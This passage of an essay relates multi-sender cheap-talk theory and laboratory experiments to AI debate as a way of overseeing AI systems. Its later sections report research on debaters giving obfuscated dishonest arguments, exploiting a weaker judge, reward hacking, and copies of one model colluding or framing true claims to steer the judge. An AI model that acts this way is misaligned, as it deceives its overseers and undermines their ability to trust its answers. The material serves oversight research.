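Lu requires a stronger form of robustness than Ambrus and Lu do. The players know that each sender's observation is close to the truth, but they don't know what kind of small error he makes and may disagree about it. An equilibrium is robust if every player's strategy remains nearly optimal for every such error. When the state lies on a line, the robust equilibria, apart from special cases, divide the line into intervals, and only one sender changes his message at each border. A sender who is unsure which side of a border the other sender has observed therefore has no strong reason to care. Ambrus and Lu's code is not robust in this sense because both messages can change at the same border.

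What remains is partial revelation, as with a single sender. Suppose all states on a long line are equally likely. For almost all pairs of opposed biases, the receiver's average squared error in the best of these equilibria approaches

(2/3)(|b1| + |b2|)²

as the line gets longer. If the absolute values add up to 7, this is about 33, so she typically misses by nearly 6. If the senders lean the same way, her error grows without limit as the line gets longer, and a second sender who is at least as biased as the first adds nothing. Without errors, opposed senders were the harder case.

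Lu expects this test to be much less restrictive in several dimensions. In a plane, the borders where a sender changes his message are curves, and one sender's curves can cross the other's at isolated points without requiring the two to coordinate. Battaglini's construction has no borders because each sender's number varies smoothly with what he sees, so a small error moves the action only slightly.

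## Competing advisers in practice: laboratory experiments and AI debate

Battaglini proved that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but not that people would play it. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the senders' reports carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Economists have run the game in the laboratory to see what people do, since there they know the true state and can use payments to give the senders biases.

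### Two circles

Vespa and Wilson put 249 students into groups of three, each with two senders and a receiver. The state was a point on each of two circles, in whole degrees, which makes 129,600 possible states. Because circles have no edges, no pair of reports could point to an impossible state. Each sender saw both points and recommended a point on each circle, and the receiver then chose a point on each. Each player earned $20 if the choice matched their ideal, minus $8 for every 45 degrees of distance, with a minimum of $5. Everyone played five rounds in each role and then five more as a receiver, using recommendations from other groups.

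The biases were always perpendicular and about 60 degrees long. In the simplest version, each sender was biased on only one circle, with biases of (0, 60) and (60, 0). In other versions, Vespa and Wilson rotated these biases partly, to (−30, 50) and (50, 30), or fully, to (−45, 45) and (45, 45), so that each sender was biased on both circles. In theory, the rotation makes no difference.

In practice, rotation made a large difference. On a scale where 0 means that the receiver learned nothing and 100 means that she found the exact state, the average score in the last five rounds was 77 without rotation, 56 with partial rotation and 39 with full rotation. Without rotation, 58 of 240 choices were exactly right, compared with one in 665 in the two rotated versions.

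The senders mostly did what the theory allows, shifting their recommendations in the direction of their bias, on average roughly as far as their own ideal point. This exaggeration is harmless when the biases are perpendicular.

Suppose the state is 100 degrees on both circles and the biases are fully rotated. Sender 1, with a bias of (−45, 45), recommends his ideal point, (55, 145). Sender 2, with a bias of (45, 45), exaggerates twice as much and recommends (190, 190). Sender 1's two figures still add up to 200, and sender 2's are still equal. The receiver can conclude from these two facts that the state is (100, 100).

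The students instead treated the circles as two separate questions. On the first circle, where the biases are opposed, a typical receiver who saw 55 and 190 would choose the midpoint, 122.5. On the second circle, where both senders lean the same way, most receivers took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often close to the sender's bias. In equilibrium, a receiver should shift her choice on each circle by half a degree for every degree of disagreement on the other. Vespa and Wilson estimated that the actual shifts were 0.05 degrees or less, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

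People missed this part of the equilibrium. If receivers had combined the recommendations correctly, they would have scored 72 with full rotation instead of 39. The remaining loss came from senders who did not exaggerate in the direction of their bias.

Receivers could have achieved their good result without rotation even if they didn't understand how the two circles were connected. When the biases on a circle were opposed, they gave more weight to the less biased sender. If one sender has no bias on a circle, this habit leads receivers to follow him, as they would in equilibrium.

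Vespa and Wilson conclude that whoever designs a consultation should try to frame the questions so that each adviser is unbiased on one of them. In their experiment, extra practice as a receiver made no substantial difference. They tested only perpendicular biases, so it is unclear how people would handle the slanted axes of Battaglini's general construction.

### Contradictory reports

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used a simpler experiment to test what happens when two reports conflict. They had 492 students in Taiwan play eight games of 50 rounds each. The state was one of four cells in a square, identified by left or right and up or down. The receiver wanted to choose the correct cell, which was only each sender's second choice. In the equilibrium of the basic game, sender 1 truthfully reports left or right, and sender 2 truthfully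 reports up or down.

In the last 30 rounds, receivers found the correct cell 48% of the time with two senders and 39% with one. Guessing would have given 25%. The second sender helped, but much less than the theory predicts.

One reason is that, in some states of the basic game, a sender should tell the truth only if he thinks there is at least a 9 in 13 chance that the other sender will too. Lai and colleagues therefore designed a version in which each sender agrees with the receiver about his own dimension, whatever the other sender reports. Accuracy rose to 73%, compared with 45% for a single sender with the same payoffs.

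Restricting what each sender could say was even simpler and worked better. In the basic game, each sender recommended a complete cell, so the two recommendations could contradict each other. When Lai and colleagues allowed sender 1 to say only "left" or "right" and sender 2 only "up" or "down", accuracy rose from 48% to 84%. Receivers no longer had to work out which half of each recommendation to believe, and senders could no longer recommend their own favorite cell.

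This also seems to remove the difficulty with rotated questions. In another game, sender 1 had to report a diagonal, such as "left-up or right-down", which the receiver had to combine with sender 2's "up" or "down". Accuracy was again 84%. With only four cells, the inference is easy, but the result suggests that Vespa and Wilson's receivers might have done better if each sender had reported one number instead of a complete recommendation.

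Lai and colleagues then removed the right-down cell, so that "right" and "down" became incompatible reports. To deter lies, the receiver would have to answer this pair with left-up at least 80% of the time, as if both senders had lied. Receivers did so only 21% of the time. They usually believed one of the two senders, which made lying profitable. Both reports and the final choice matched the state in 50% of rounds, down from 84%.

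Such beliefs fail Battaglini's test of small errors, and the students did not hold them either. When Lai and colleagues asked receivers at the end what state they would infer from "right" and "down", none answered left-up.

### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two AI systems answer a question and argue for their answers before a judge, who is usually a human but may be a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, which receives the reward. This is meant to make each debater expose the flaws in the other's argument, narrowing the dispute to a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

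Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple version of this game. The true answer depends on a list of facts, and each debater reveals one fact per round. The judge can check only one fact in the whole debate. One check is enough to discourage false statements, because the opponent can point out a lie for the judge to check.

If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the debate leads to the truth, since an honest debater can reveal every relevant fact alone. Just one more fact can make the outcome completely wrong. Suppose each debater has ten turns, and the question is whether eleven statements are all true. If they are, the debater who says so has to establish all eleven in ten turns. The opponent only has to avoid helping, and the judge will still think that at least one statement is probably false.

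Comparing debate with Battaglini's model is an interpretation, since Kovařík and Carey do not draw on the cheap-talk literature. They treat debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In both theories, a poorly informed judge listens to two well-informed parties, but the parties have different reasons to be honest.

Battaglini's senders care about the action the receiver takes, and each would prefer the truth to many other outcomes, whereas debaters care about winning. If two debaters defend opposite answers to one question, their interests are directly opposed, which is one of the parallel cases that Battaglini's construction excludes.

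Such a debate would be useless if the judge had no way to test the debaters' claims. Suppose one debater earns a reward if the judge says yes and the other earns it if she says no. If she can't test what they say, they face the same contest whether the true answer is yes or no. In a zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so the judge will say yes equally often in both cases.

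A debate can therefore inform the judge only to the extent that she can check something, even if only whether an argument makes sense. This is also why debaters need to answer each other. A reply can direct the judge to a mistake in the other side's argument, whereas in Battaglini's model, letting the second sender hear the first's report usually allows the first to steer the second.

Splitting a complicated question into several debates does not restore Battaglini's mechanism. Kovařík and Carey note that any n-dimensional question can become n one-dimensional debates. But if the debaters take opposite sides in every debate, the judge never gets to ask either debater about something on which that debater agrees with her.

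Another difference, which favors debate, is that a developer can set the debaters' rewards before training starts, whereas Battaglini's receiver cannot commit in advance to how she will respond. The developer can therefore design rules under which honesty is the debaters' best strategy.

### A protocol that rewards honesty

Rules of this kind have to deal with the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can sometimes produce an argument so complicated that the opponent cannot find its flaw in a reasonable time.

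*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution for questions that can be broken down robustly enough. Suppose Alice, one of two AI debaters, has to show that most of the 90 papers on a subject support a claim. She says that 60 do. If most do not, at most 45 support it, so at least 15 of her 60 statements must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 60 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one. The debate then moves to that paper, and Alice has to defend her statement about it by breaking the question down again. After a fixed number of steps, a human judges the remaining claim.

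If Alice had said that only 46 of the 90 papers supported the claim, one or two errors could overturn it, and Bob would have to check nearly all of them. The protocol therefore lets him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small mistakes.

With five steps, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim in one debate may be as low as 1 in 1,024. Catching Alice with 95% probability would then take about 3,000 debates. That is a lot, but checking everything could mean examining 90⁵ claims, or about 5.9 billion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgment.

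In their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, which means it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. Battaglini's senders have a weaker reason to be honest, because each sender's case for telling the truth assumes that the other will too. The Taiwanese experiment suggests that this difference matters, since accuracy was much higher when honesty did not depend on trust. But the guarantee assumes that the final human judgments are right, and it covers only questions that Alice can break down robustly.

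### How judges respond to debates

Real judges have prior beliefs, and a debate may fail to change them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several AI models. Each question had one true and one false answer and concerned one of ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different answer in three turns of up to 100 words.

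Human judges gave the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterward. In a comparison condition, a single AI system argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Debate helped people, but the debate group started almost nine points below chance, so random guessing would also have improved its score. After the debate, it was less than eight points above chance. Combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to confident ones worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

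Among AI judges without an assigned belief, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger AI judges probably already knew many of the answers.

Debate may also be useful for training, its original purpose. According to Carro and colleagues' review, Zachary Kenton and colleagues showed in 2026 that training through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. In another 2026 experiment, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

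### When AI advisers have aims of their own

Battaglini's model becomes more relevant if AI systems care about what people do with their answers, and not just about winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win honestly in several ways, depending on which true claims it presents, how it frames them and in what order. It can therefore influence the judge on other matters while still leading her to the correct verdict. An adviser in Battaglini's equilibrium cannot do this, because the receiver learns everything that matters for her action.

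However, two AI advisers may not have different aims. If they are copies of one model, any bias they have is likely to point in the same direction. The receiver would then have to rely on the less extreme report, which leaves her vulnerable to errors and collusion. If the copies act as a single agent, she effectively has only one adviser.

Assigning the copies opposite answers may not solve the problem. Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive to collude only if the debaters have no other goals. Kovařík and Carey warn that under other reward schemes, two debaters may overlook each other's mistakes. Two copies that share a goal beyond the debate would have a similar reason to cooperate.

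Copies may also make the same mistakes. Battaglini's advisers both know the truth, but if two AI systems share a false belief, comparing their reports will not reveal it. Carro and colleagues found signs of this problem among AI judges. Increasing a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. In the three-judge panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%).

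Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that used different models, but did not help panels of identical models. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole effect. They instilled the false beliefs through prompts, so the experiment shows how shared errors persist in a group, but not how often different models share them naturally.

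### Asking each system the right question

Battaglini's central idea could still be useful. It is to ask each system about what it has no reason to distort, given what the other will report. Suppose a company wants to know how many hours its programmers should spend on making a product faster and how many on testing it. One AI system tends to favor speed and the other testing. The company can ask the first system how many hours to spend on testing and the second how many to spend on speed.

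This works only if the company makes two separate decisions. If it decides only whether to release the product, the system that favors speed may understate the need for testing so that a faster product is released sooner. A debate about whether to release the product has the same limitation, because it ends in a single verdict.

The laboratory results suggest that each system in such a consultation should answer only its own question, as in the Taiwanese game with two messages per sender. They also suggest that if the biases are rotated, a program should combine the answers, since people are likely to overlook the connection between them.

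The harder problem is finding out which way each system is biased. People can often guess what a car manufacturer wants from a law on air pollution, but an AI system's bias may be unknown even to its developer. The min rule of Meyer and colleagues still requires the company to know the range of possible directions of bias.

Asking separate questions also means the company can't catch a lie by looking for contradictions between the two answers. It would have to check some of the answers independently, or let the systems challenge each other's reasoning as they would in a debate.
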